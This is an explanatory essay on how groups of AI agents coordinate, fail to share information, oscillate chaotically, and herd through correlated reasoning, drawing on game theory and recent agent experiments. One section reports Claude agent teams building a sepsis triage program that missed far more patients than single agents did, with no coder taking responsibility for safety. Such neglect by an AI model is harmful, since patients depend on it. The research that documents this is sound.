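In *Economic Theory of Teams*, Marschak and Radner ask how best to provide information and distribute it among a team's members. The answer can be hard to compute. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* reports that Radner showed simple linear rules to be optimal when the unknowns follow a bell curve and costs are quadratic, but that Tsitsiklis and Athans later proved the general problem NP-hard. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time.

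Exchanging messages doesn't guarantee that agents use the facts, either. Anthropic tested this with "hidden profiles", a design from research on human groups. Four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job or two properties. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while only one agent knew each decisive fact. They discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

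Most of these groups would have done better by tossing a coin, which would have been right 50% of the time, than by discussing the question. In human groups too, people don't mention facts that only they know, or they stop pressing them once the others seem to agree.

Telling agents to pay more attention to a lone dissenter might help, but it could also make them easier to fool. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could have caught the liar by comparing the reports, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62% as the scout lied more often. Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. It was the strongest model in both tests, which suggests that better judgement can help with both problems, whereas a general rule to trust others more, or less, would help with one and worsen the other.

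### Shared projects

Agents working on the same software project have a common goal and plenty of opportunity to talk. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents shared a forum and a code repository. To change the shared code, an agent had to propose the change and get it merged.

Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but often interfered with each other's work. The share of their proposals that were merged fell steeply as the groups grew. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 and 980 proposals, respectively, and completed few of them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely by avoiding joint work. The typical agent was the only one working on its files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 shared code heavily and still got most of it merged.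 Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

The games were bad in every case, so a high merge rate is at best a sign that agents can work together, and is only weak evidence that they achieve anything by it. Agents do better on work that needs less coordination. When 45 Mythos Preview agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws, they found 266 and chose their own specialities. They were about as efficient as agents working alone in the parts of the code that both groups covered.

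Apart from problems of coordination, a team may not keep the priorities that its members have when they work alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* by asking teams of Claude agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because catching 95% of the cases in the test data would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

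In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for Mythos Preview's teams than for its single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaved alone, or in a team on one task, was therefore a poor guide to how its teams would behave on another task.

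Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave problems to others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, controlling for these behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task by 84%, from 24.1 points to 3.9. On the recommender task, the reduction was only 16% and not statistically significant. The 84% is not a firm causal estimate, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random.

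They also tried several ways of organising the teams. The table shows how many points each way added to an ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the models, with the single agent for comparison.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
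| Team with lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. The safety document was a specification that the project manager wrote and shared before dividing up the work. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the program, and seems to have helped by making each coder more cautious. Neither measure was reliable alone, but together they brought sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. On the recommender, teams with both measures came within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points short.

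Peer review did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably close it either. This counts against the idea that a shared goal is enough, since these coders had been explicitly given that goal. Closing the gap required giving one agent a clear duty to act on the goal.

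The failure also differs from the traps in congestion games, because a single coder could have saved patients without anyone else's cooperation by testing the finished program and repairing it. If every coder had given safety as much weight as the single agent did, the team's result would not have been an equilibrium. The coders apparently treated their own modules as the goal. That is a reasonable way to follow instructions and often a safe one, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can also do damage.

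The size of these gaps is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because Srinivasan and colleagues chose tasks on which earlier work had already found that teams did worse, and they tested only Claude models. They also found a similar pattern when agents wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. An AI judge rated proposals from teams of Opus 4.1 agents as less ethical than those from a single agent, but rated the teams' proposals as more ethical than the single agent's when an independent ethics lead was added. For most of the other models, the gap between teams and single agents on this task was smaller.

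## Why can a growing population of sensible agents oscillate or become chaotic?

In the last two sections, agents got stuck in poor equilibria. A population can also fail to settle at all, even when its only equilibrium is the best outcome for everyone. The standard example is again a choice between two roads. No driver has a bad incentive, and traffic fails to settle only when there are too many cars.

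### Two roads and a learning rule

Suppose N hundred cars make the same trip every day. A share x of them use a wide road, where the trip takes αNx minutes, and the rest use a narrow road, where it takes βN(1 − x) minutes. Each extra hundred cars adds α minutes to the trip on the wide road and β minutes on the narrow one.

No driver can gain by switching when the two times are equal, which happens when x equals

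b = β / (α + β).

This is the only equilibrium, because if everyone took one road, the other would be empty and take no time. This split also minimizes total travel time, which is proportional to αx² + β(1 − x)². The slope of that expression, 2αx − 2β(1 − x), is zero at the equilibrium. The price of anarchy is therefore 1, and a toll could not reduce total travel time.

The navigation agents don't know b, so they have to learn it. Each agent keeps a weight for each road, which is its probability of choosing that road. After each day it multiplies each weight by e^(−ε × the road's time) and rescales the two weights to add up to 1. The number ε is the learning rate. This rule, the multiplicative weights update, is one of the most widely used in machine learning and game theory. It turns the weights into x·e^(−εαNx) and (1 − x)·e^(−εβN(1 − x)), so the next day's share on the wide road is

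x / (x + (1 − x)·e^(a(x − b))), where a = εN(α + β).

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) analysed this model in *The route to chaos in routing games*. Their version multiplies each road's weight by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's travel time, so their a contains ln(1/(1 − ε)) instead of ε, which makes little difference when ε is small.

The rule is simpler in terms of the odds x/(1 − x), whose logarithm falls by a(x − b) each day. Now suppose the share is slightly off, by a gap g = x − b. Near b, a change in the log odds moves the share by b(1 − b) times as much, so the next day's gap is about

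(1 − ab(1 − b)) × g.

If ab(1 − b) is below 1, the gap shrinks steadily. If it is between 1 and 2, the agents overshoot, but by less each time. If it is above 2, they overshoot by more each time. The population can therefore settle only while a is below 2/(b(1 − b)).

For example, let α = 0.3, β = 0.7 and ε = 0.1. At the best split, 70% of the cars take the wide road. The threshold for a is 2/0.21, or about 9.52, and a is N/10, so the traffic settles at N = 95 but not at N = 96, which is only about 1% more cars on the same roads with the same kind of agents. With more cars, a given imbalance adds more minutes of travel. Since the agents respond to travel time, they all respond more strongly to the same imbalance at the same time.

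The table shows the percentage of cars on the wide road in four runs of this example.

| Day | N = 50 | N = 120 | N = 160 | N = 160, slightly different start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 75.3 | 99.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 75.6 | 86.2 | 86.1 |
| 3 | 70.0 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 32.0 |
| 4 | 70.0 | 81.9 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 70.0 | 94.3 | 98.1 | 98.4 |
| 9 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 36.2 | 40.1 |
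| 15 | 70.0 | 46.2 | 79.0 | 56.9 |
| 16 | 70.0 | 93.7 | 47.1 | 91.5 |

With 5,000 cars, the agents find the best split in two days. With 12,000, the split ends up alternating between about 94% and 46%. With 16,000, no pattern appears in sixteen days, and an initial difference of 0.1 percentage points grows to 44 points.

### When is it chaos?

A short run that looks irregular doesn't prove chaos, since it may turn into a long cycle. The usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent λ, the average rate at which a tiny gap between two runs grows, with the gap growing like e^(λt). *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls a positive λ "a defining signature of chaos".

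Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke gave another definition, in which a rule is chaotic if it has cycles of every length and also an uncountable set of starting points from which any two runs keep coming arbitrarily close and moving apart again. They proved in 1975 that a continuous rule for a single number meets this definition if even one run falls twice in a row and then, on the next step, climbs back to its value before the two falls or higher.

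The road example meets this test's conditions at N = 200. Starting from 20%, the share on the wide road goes to 99.98%, 93.2%, 11.7% and 99.99%, so from day 1 it falls twice and then climbs above its day 1 level. If the run continues, however, it settles into a predictable three-day cycle of roughly 99.99%, 97.1% and 12.9%. Li and Yorke's theorem guarantees that irregular runs exist, but an ordinary starting point may not lead to one, so a theorem that proves "chaos" in learning can imply less disorder than the word suggests.

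Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, proved that two agents are enough to produce cycles or chaos. When both agents start with the same probabilities on two identical roads, almost every run ends in a two-step cycle. The paper also found Li–Yorke chaos on unequal roads. But its agents had learning rates extremely close to 1, so they switched almost completely to whichever road was better last time.

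Chotibut and colleagues showed that enough traffic takes the system past its threshold, however small the learning rate. If the best split is exactly half and half, almost every run then ends in a two-day cycle. With any other best split, enough traffic makes the rule chaotic in Li and Yorke's sense. As traffic grows toward that level, cycles can double in length from two days to four, eight and so on. The results extend to more than two roads, delays that rise faster than linearly, agents with different learning rates, and large but finite populations.

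### Right on average

The average share on the wide road converges to exactly b, however much the traffic swings. Each day the log odds fall by a(x − b). Because the log odds stay within fixed limits, these changes must average zero in the long run, and so must x − b.

Over the three-day cycle at N = 200, the average driver spends about 75 minutes on the road, compared with 42 minutes at the best split. The averages for the roads don't show this delay. On average, 70% of the cars take the wide road and each road takes 42 minutes, the same as at the best split. Drivers take longer because most of them are on the crowded road every day. On the third day, for example, 87% of the cars are on the narrow road, which takes about two hours, while the wide road takes about eight minutes.

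Chotibut and colleagues give a formula for this loss. The average cost, as a multiple of the lowest possible cost, is

1 + (variance of x) / (b(1 − b)).

In the three-day cycle, this multiple is 1.78. With two identical roads and very heavy traffic, each day nearly everyone crowds onto one road, and the multiple approaches 2, the worst possible value. The price of anarchy is 1 throughout because it measures only equilibria, which these agents never reach.

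These agents are sensible only in the sense that their rule is reasonable from day to day, but they don't check whether it is working. A driver who always took the same road, whichever it was, would have averaged 42 minutes instead of 75. A capable agent should notice this, and a more capable one might spot the three-day pattern and avoid the crowd. Many automated systems are like the agents in this model, because their designers fix the rule in advance.

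### Slower learning and other rules

An obvious remedy is for agents to react less as they gain experience, as the standard guarantees for this kind of learning require. If the learning rate on day n is 0.1/√n, it drops below the stability threshold for the example's 200 cars on day 5. With ten times the traffic, that takes until day 442, because the wait grows with the square of the number of cars.

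Chotibut and colleagues think this makes the remedy impractical for a big city, where the wait could be hundreds of years. They also note that if traffic grows in proportion to √n, the agents may never settle. These objections matter less for software. Agents that update every second would complete 442 updates in about seven minutes. A more serious drawback is that the learning rate keeps falling after the traffic has settled. The longer the agents have been running, the more slowly they respond when a road closes, and a population that can't recover from a disturbance isn't globally stable.

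A small change to the rule can also help. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that if agents multiply each weight by 1 − ε × cost, instead of by (1 − ε) raised to the power of the cost, they converge in every congestion game, even if their learning rates differ. The change matters even though textbooks treat the two rules as nearly interchangeable. The proof requires every multiplier to stay positive, so ε must be below 1 divided by the highest possible cost. That cost rises with the number of cars, so agents must still learn more slowly as the population grows.

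According to *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026), convergence guarantees generally depend on scaling the learning rate down by the worst congestion the network could suffer, so agents barely respond to the delays they actually experience. Agents that respond at a normal rate oscillate or become chaotic once the population is large enough.

The instability also depends on all the agents adjusting at once. Like agents that share a goal, agents in a congestion game always settle if they make their improvements one at a time. Even partial staggering helps. If only a tenth of the agents, chosen at random, adjust on a given day, the gap changes by a tenth as much, and the threshold in the example rises from 95 to 952. Limits on how fast agents may act can have a similar effect.

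The problem also appears in simulations by Appavoo and colleagues, cited by Chotibut and colleagues, in which 20 devices chose among three wireless networks. Two standard learning rules, including this one, failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy choice. *Performance Analysis of Dynamic Equilibria in Joint Path Selection and Congestion Control* (2025) models agents that move to less loaded paths through a computer network, and finds regular oscillation across nearly the whole range of settings. The number of agents on each path repeats with a fixed period, and the system approaches this pattern exponentially fast from any start. Such a network is stable in the sense that its behaviour is predictable, even though load keeps shifting between paths.

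### Games with many players

In the two-road model, every agent faces the same choice, and adding agents only adds traffic. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied games without this structure. They drew every payoff at random, then held the game fixed while the players learned. Each player scored its possible actions by how well they would have done in the past and chose high-scoring actions more often.

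Three things determined how the players behaved:

- **Memory.** Players that quickly forgot old results tended to settle on a single outcome.
- **Intensity of choice.** This is how strongly a player favours its best-scoring action. Weak preferences also made settling more likely.
- **How far the players' interests agreed.** When players with long memories had opposed interests, their behaviour was often chaotic. When their interests agreed, they settled, but on one of many possible outcomes.

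Sanders and colleagues calculated that the range of settings in which players reliably reach a single resting point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. They conclude that chaos may be the norm in complicated games with many players. That conclusion is a little too strong for players with shared interests, because the calculation shows only that they are no longer guaranteed to reach a single resting point. They may still settle, though possibly in the wrong place, as discussed earlier.

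The result also depends on every player affecting every other. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023) studies players that use Q-learning and interact only with their neighbours in a network. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's value and occasionally explores by choosing other actions. In a ring, where each player has two neighbours, the amount of exploration needed for stability didn't depend on the number of players. In a fully connected network it did, and densely connected players could cycle or become chaotic even in small groups. A related paper, *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), gives a level of exploration that is enough for Q-learning to settle on a unique equilibrium in any network game.

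So the number of agents matters less than how many others each one reacts to. Exploration also has a drawback, because an agent that explores a lot often chooses actions it believes to be worse. In the extreme case, agents would ignore payoffs altogether, which would make them stable but useless.

### Is there a rule that always works?

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that no continuous learning rule without randomness or memory reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. Under such a rule, the players' current strategies fully determine their next ones.

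The proof uses a two-player variant of rock-paper-scissors. All possible pairs of strategies, including randomised ones, form a four-dimensional solid with no holes. The Nash equilibria form a closed loop inside the solid. Roughly speaking, a rule that drew every starting point into the loop and kept it there would have to open a hole in the solid, which no continuous rule can do. So some starting points must end up elsewhere.

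The game is a special case because it has exact ties between payoffs, which almost any small change would break. Milionis and colleagues found rules that do converge for games without such ties, but the time needed to find the right rule for a given game grows exponentially with the game's size, unless a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory is true. Settling for an approximate equilibrium doesn't always help either. For games close to their example, with payoffs between 0 and 1, no rule of this kind converges even to outcomes where each player could gain at most about 0.09 by switching.

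*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) adds that the result for exact equilibria uses the strictest of several reasonable definitions of convergence. The restriction on memory and randomness also matters a great deal for AI agents, which usually have both. Milionis and colleagues acknowledge that random rules can converge to approximate equilibria almost certainly. Their theorem is best read as a warning against assuming that agents will eventually reach an equilibrium because one exists, not as proof that language-model agents won't reach one.

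### May's condition

People who worry about large systems of any kind often cite the ecologist Robert May, who asked in 1972 whether a large complex system will be stable. Most ecologists then believed that complexity made ecosystems with many species more stable. May used a deliberately crude model to argue that complexity makes them less stable.

*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) sets out the assumptions. There are S species near an equilibrium, and any two of them interact with probability C. The strengths of the interactions are random, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Left alone, each species returns to its equilibrium level at a rate d. For large S, the system is almost certainly stable if

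σ√(SC) < d

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is larger. Adding species, links or stronger interactions can therefore each tip it over.

In a population of agents, S would be the number of agents and σ the typical strength of one agent's influence on another. SC is roughly the number of others that directly influence each agent. If d = 1 and σ = 0.1, the limit is about 100 direct influences per agent. A thousand agents that each react to a tenth of the others are right at the limit, whereas a million agents that each react to 50 others are within it. As in the network games, adding agents affects stability only if it gives each agent more connections.

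May's instability also differs from that of the drivers on the two roads. The drivers overshoot because they adjust in steps, and they would settle if the steps were small enough. In May's model, change is continuous, and disturbances grow through chains of influence between species. Slowing every species equally would only make the disturbances grow more slowly.

The argument has drawn criticism for fifty years, much of it about the assumption that interactions are random. *Conditional Random Matrix Ensembles and the Stability of Dynamical Systems* (2015) argues that ignoring a system's structure can make even a very small system look less stable than it is. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* (2016) cites an early objection that May didn't check whether the equilibrium is possible, given that populations can't be negative.

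Observations also fit poorly with May's broad conclusion. *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) notes that rainforests, with their many closely connected species, tend to be stable, while sparser arctic communities fluctuate wildly. The same paper shows that stability rises with size and interaction strength in some random systems, even without special structure. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (2026) revisits the problem without random matrices and also rejects May's conclusion. *Higher-order interactions in random Lotka-Volterra communities* (2024), however, reports that decades of refinements have mainly shown that the stability limit moves but doesn't disappear.

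Rainforests probably wouldn't have troubled May, who took his result as a reason to look for the "devious strategies" by which real ecosystems stay stable. Evolution has had a long time to remove unstable combinations of species, and a new population of AI agents hasn't been through a similar process. But designers can choose which agents react to which. May's condition gives them a reason to limit connections and strong influences, but it can't predict whether a particular population will be stable. Even when it correctly predicts instability, the population may move to another equilibrium.

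### Has anyone measured chaos in groups of language models?

Researchers have shown that a single language model can be chaotic in the technical sense, but they don't appear to have shown this for a population of language-model agents.

The single-model result comes from *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026). A language model normally produces text one token at a time, and each chosen token is added to the input before the model produces the next. Jones instead fed back a blend of all the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and kept the rest of the input fixed. This makes the model a continuous rule, like the one for the two roads.

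Depending on two settings, the model either repeated a loop of text or became chaotic, with positive Lyapunov exponents measured over long runs. Jones found this in three families of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. In one small model, the loops repeatedly doubled in length before chaos began. The intervals between doublings shrank by a factor that approached 4.669, a constant that the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum found in many simple systems. Chotibut and colleagues also compare their traffic results with this constant.

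This is very strong evidence of chaos, but Jones stresses that ordinary text generation is a different system. The closest the study comes to a group is a pair of copies that received a mixture of each other's blended tokens. The difference between the copies grew at roughly the rate predicted by the theory of coupled chaotic systems.

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) provides the main evidence for groups that communicate in ordinary text. In its experiments, committees of five agents discussed a policy question, such as how to finance health care, for 20 rounds and then chose among three options. One set of committees ran on a small Qwen model with all randomness removed, so repeating a run gave exactly the same transcript. The researchers then tested 20 versions of each of 12 questions, changing the wording but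 not the meaning. The committees' preferences drifted apart over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed. Rewording usually mattered less when the agents judged without discussion.

Shimao and colleagues also ran commercial models several times with identical wording. They measured how fast the committees' average preferences diverged between rounds 3 and 20, using the slope of the logarithm of the distance. On the health-care question this was:

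| Committee | No assigned roles | Assigned roles |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of GPT-4.1-mini | 0.022 | 0.054 |
| Five different models | 0.095 | 0.052 |

The slope resembles a Lyapunov exponent, and at 0.095 the distance grows about fivefold over those rounds. A positive slope can also arise without chaos. Commercial models vary a little from run to run even on their most predictable setting. If these random differences merely accumulated, the distance would grow with the square root of time, and the same calculation would give a slope of about 0.05. Only the mixed committee without roles has a slope clearly above that.

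Random noise can't explain the Qwen committees' results, but every agent saw the reworded question again in every round, so the rewording kept pushing the committees apart throughout the discussion. A test for chaos would change only the starting point and then leave the system alone. Shimao and colleagues say they haven't proved chaos in the strict sense. Despite these doubts, their results still show that a committee can give a well-argued recommendation that would have been different if someone had phrased the question slightly differently. They also found a partial remedy, which was to show agents only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15. This slowed the divergence in all four scenarios tested.

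*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026), a follow-up, comes closer to a proper test. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai kept the question the same and made one small change to the model's internal state while it was producing a particular token. Where the top two candidates for that token were nearly tied, the text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials. Where one candidate was clearly ahead, it changed in none of 2,560. They then let 15 of the changed discussions run to the end. All 15 still differed in their text, but only 3 reached a different decision. A tiny change can therefore alter a group's decision. The study wasn't designed to show whether the group amplified the change more than a single model would have, and they don't claim to have found chaos.

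One difficulty is that the mathematics of chaos doesn't quite fit language models. Lyapunov exponents describe how almost infinitely small gaps between trajectories grow over a very long time. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) points out that a model's state during a conversation is the entire text so far, so the state keeps getting longer and never returns to an earlier one. Researchers can still study loops and sensitivity in the most recent text, but only with modified definitions.

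It is also unclear whether language-model agents would behave like the drivers in the two-road model. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models of large populations typically assume a smooth response to incentives, and that nobody knows whether real populations of language models respond that way. Language-model agents might do better than the drivers by noticing that everyone keeps switching, but they might do worse in some games. According to *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), agents that rely on prompts alone have trouble reaching stable outcomes, especially when the equilibrium requires them to randomise, as it does for the film star and the fan with their two cafés.

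The two-road model would be a natural place to look for chaos. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) had 18 language-model agents choose routes repeatedly, in games borrowed from a study of human players. One could start two such groups almost identically and see whether the gap between them grows exponentially. But with 18 agents, the smallest possible difference in traffic is one car, or about 6% of the total, so the gap could not grow much before reaching its limit. A convincing test would need a much larger population, or would have to track small changes in each agent's probabilities instead of its choices.

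## What happens when many agents reason alike?

The drivers in the two-road model crowd onto one road because they all react to the same delays in the same way. Language-model agents may share much more than a learning rule. Many run on the same model, and different models learn from much of the same text, so agents can make the same choice at the same moment without reacting to one another.

### How correlation adds up

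Suppose N agents each decide whether to send a job to a shared server, and each does so with probability p. Average demand is Np, whether or not the agents think alike. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that mean, is another matter. Each agent contributes p(1 − p) by itself, and each agent's link with each of the N − 1 others adds ρp(1 − p). Here ρ is the correlation between two agents' choices, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. The total, as Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, write it, is

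Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 100 agents and p = 0.5, average demand is 50. If the server can handle 60 jobs, the correlation makes a large difference.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of demand | Chance of more than 60 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | about 2% |
| 0.2 | about 23 | about a third |
| 1 | 50 | half |

In the last row, demand is always either 0 or 100.

Adding agents smooths out demand only if they are independent. With a million independent agents, the standard deviation of demand is 500, or 0.05% of the population. With a correlation of 0.2, it is about 224,000, or 22%. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) use the term "floor" for the variation that never averages out. Their study of trading agents found higher correlation among more capable models.

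The formula describes swings around average demand, but agents that reason alike can also shift the average itself by making the same mistake. If every agent overestimates the free capacity and sends a job with probability 0.7, average demand is 70 and the server overloads about 98% of the time. This happens even when their decisions are uncorrelated, so making the agents more independent would not fix it.

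### The El Farol problem

The economist W. Brian Arthur described the standard puzzle of this kind in 1994 and named it after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. A hundred people decide each week whether to go, and the evening is pleasant only if fewer than 60 turn up. As *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains, they can't communicate and have only past attendance to go on. Any forecast they all share turns out wrong, because everyone goes if they expect a quiet night and stays home if they expect a crowd.

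Mori and Johnson had language models play the game in groups of three or four, with room for one or two, in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. An agent gained a point for going when there was room or staying away when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. The agents received the capacity, the number of players and recent attendance, and most had a personality, such as cautious or optimistic.

With four agents and room for two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the bar in 72.5% of rounds. The smaller models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8%. Four agents deciding by coin toss would overload it in 31.25%.

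Mori and Johnson suggest that shared reasoning synchronised the agents, and more so in the larger models. The evidence for this is weak because, as they acknowledge, the runs with larger and smaller models may also have differed in personalities and in how the agents randomised. The coin-toss benchmark is also a little unfair, because the agents were told to maximise points rather than to prevent overload. If all four agents decide independently and go with the same probability, the equilibrium under this scoring rule is for each to go about 65% of the time, which overloads the bar in 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it slightly less often than that, so only the larger models' result needs a special explanation.

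Correlation doesn't seem to explain the overloading, at least in the runs where Mori and Johnson report correlation. In those runs, three large-model agents with the same personality chose whether to go to a bar with room for one. Cautious agents overloaded the bar in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. Yet the measured correlation was low in all four groups, and no higher than among agents tossing coins. The optimists went too often. Three independent agents that each go 80% of the time would overload the bar in about 90% of rounds. The measure can miss some similarity between agents, because it treats an agent that always makes the same choice as uncorrelated with the others. Even so, the main problem seems to have been a shared tendency to go too often.

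### Seven small models and one resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports a larger experiment, meant to represent devices such as cars or hospital monitors that run a small model without a reliable internet connection. Seven agents, using six old models with 124 to 410 million parameters (tiny by current standards), competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. Johnson ran the main versions 20 times at each capacity, with 500 rounds per run.

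In each round, an agent's model reads a list of recent demand figures and predicts the next one. Separate code adds up the probabilities that the model gives to figures within capacity. The result, f, is the predicted chance that there will be room. Each agent also has a disposition d between 0 and 1, and requests the resource with probability

d × f + (1 − d) × (1 − f).

An agent with d = 1 follows its model's forecast. An agent with d = 0 does the opposite, so it is most likely to make a request when its model predicts a crowd.

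Johnson compares five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Agents | Source of results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin tosses | Calculation |
| 2 | Identical models that learn | Calculation |
| 3 | Different models, no learning | Experiment |
| 4 | Different models that learn by adjusting d | Experiment |
| 5 | As level 4, but agents also form groups with others of similar disposition | Experiment |

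The ranking of the levels reversed when capacity was about half the population. Below that point, level 1 had the least overload and level 2 the most. Above it, levels 4 and 5 did best, with almost no overload when the resource was plentiful.

Forming groups helped when the resource was scarce, because it broke up larger herds. The seven agents typically split into groups of three, three and one. If members of a group all make the same choice and the groups choose independently, the variance of demand is proportional to the sum of the squared group sizes, which is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. The sum would be 49 for a single herd of seven and 7 for seven independent agents. When the resource was plentiful, grouping made overload slightly worse. In a version with 15 agents, grouping cut overload by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population and raised it by 8.9 points when capacity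 was 67%.

The crossover at one half may result more from the study's design than from anything about AI agents. The dispositions start out evenly spread between 0 and 1, so they average one half. If the models' forecasts agree, the average chance of a request is also one half, whatever the forecast, and expected demand is 3.5 regardless of capacity. Johnson reports that demand among the grouped agents stayed around three or four even when there was room for more. Such a population will usually overload a resource that serves one or two agents and rarely overload one that serves six. Agents that knew the capacity might behave differently.

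At a capacity of one, the level 5 agents overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, yet those that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Johnson concludes that some individuals profit while the system fails. But as in the El Farol study, an agent also wins by holding back when the system overloads, even though a hospital monitor that held back would not have sent its data. Agents could win by getting the resource only in the 8.5% of rounds without overload, so about nine in ten of the forecast followers' wins must have come from holding back.

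Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to "run identical cheap firmware". The level 1 result doesn't support this, because level 1 involves no language model. Each agent independently makes a request with probability C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents, so average demand equals capacity and the correlation is zero. The agents at the other levels knew neither the capacity nor the number of agents. Level 2 is much closer to identical cheap firmware, and it did worst under scarcity.

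The comparison supports telling agents the capacity and the number of competitors, then having them randomise independently. But at a capacity of one, the level 1 agents still overload the system 26% of the time and leave it idle 34% of the time, and a simple rota would avoid both problems.

### How alike are the agents?

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) measured correlation between agents in the minority game, a relative of El Farol in which an odd number of agents choose between two sides and the smaller side wins. Eleven agents played, some running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The correlation between Pro agents was between 0.16 and 0.25, depending on the mix of models, while Flash-Lite agents were almost uncorrelated.

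When all eleven agents ran on Pro, the correlation was 0.16 and the variance was 2.59 times what coin tosses would give, which agrees with the formula's factor of 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6. The Pro agents lost an average of 0.40 points per round, compared with 0.26 in a group of Flash-Lite agents and about 0.25 for coin tosses. A single Pro agent did slightly better than the ten Flash-Lite agents in its group, but six Pro agents did worse than the other five by 0.33 points. Six agents are a majority of eleven, so whenever they all choose the same side, they all lose. This was a small pilot, with at most three runs of each mix, and the lone agent's advantage could be chance.

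Chong and colleagues also tried giving each agent a private random number in its prompt. The obvious rule is to pick one side if the number is below one half, but the Pro agents' choices matched this rule only 58% of the time, and their advantage didn't return. Mori and Johnson had more success with code that reversed an agent's final choice 15% of the time. Randomising outside the model is therefore probably safer than asking the model to randomise.

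Agents can also make the same choice when they have a huge number of options. Anthropic reports that when 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model. But agents in the same situation may still make the same mistake together, as the ones that flooded the job queue did.

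In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can control this similarity. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some only had to give a valid answer, some tried to match an unseen partner's answer, and some tried to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two answers matched.

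| Task | Two people | Two copies of a model | Random pair of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

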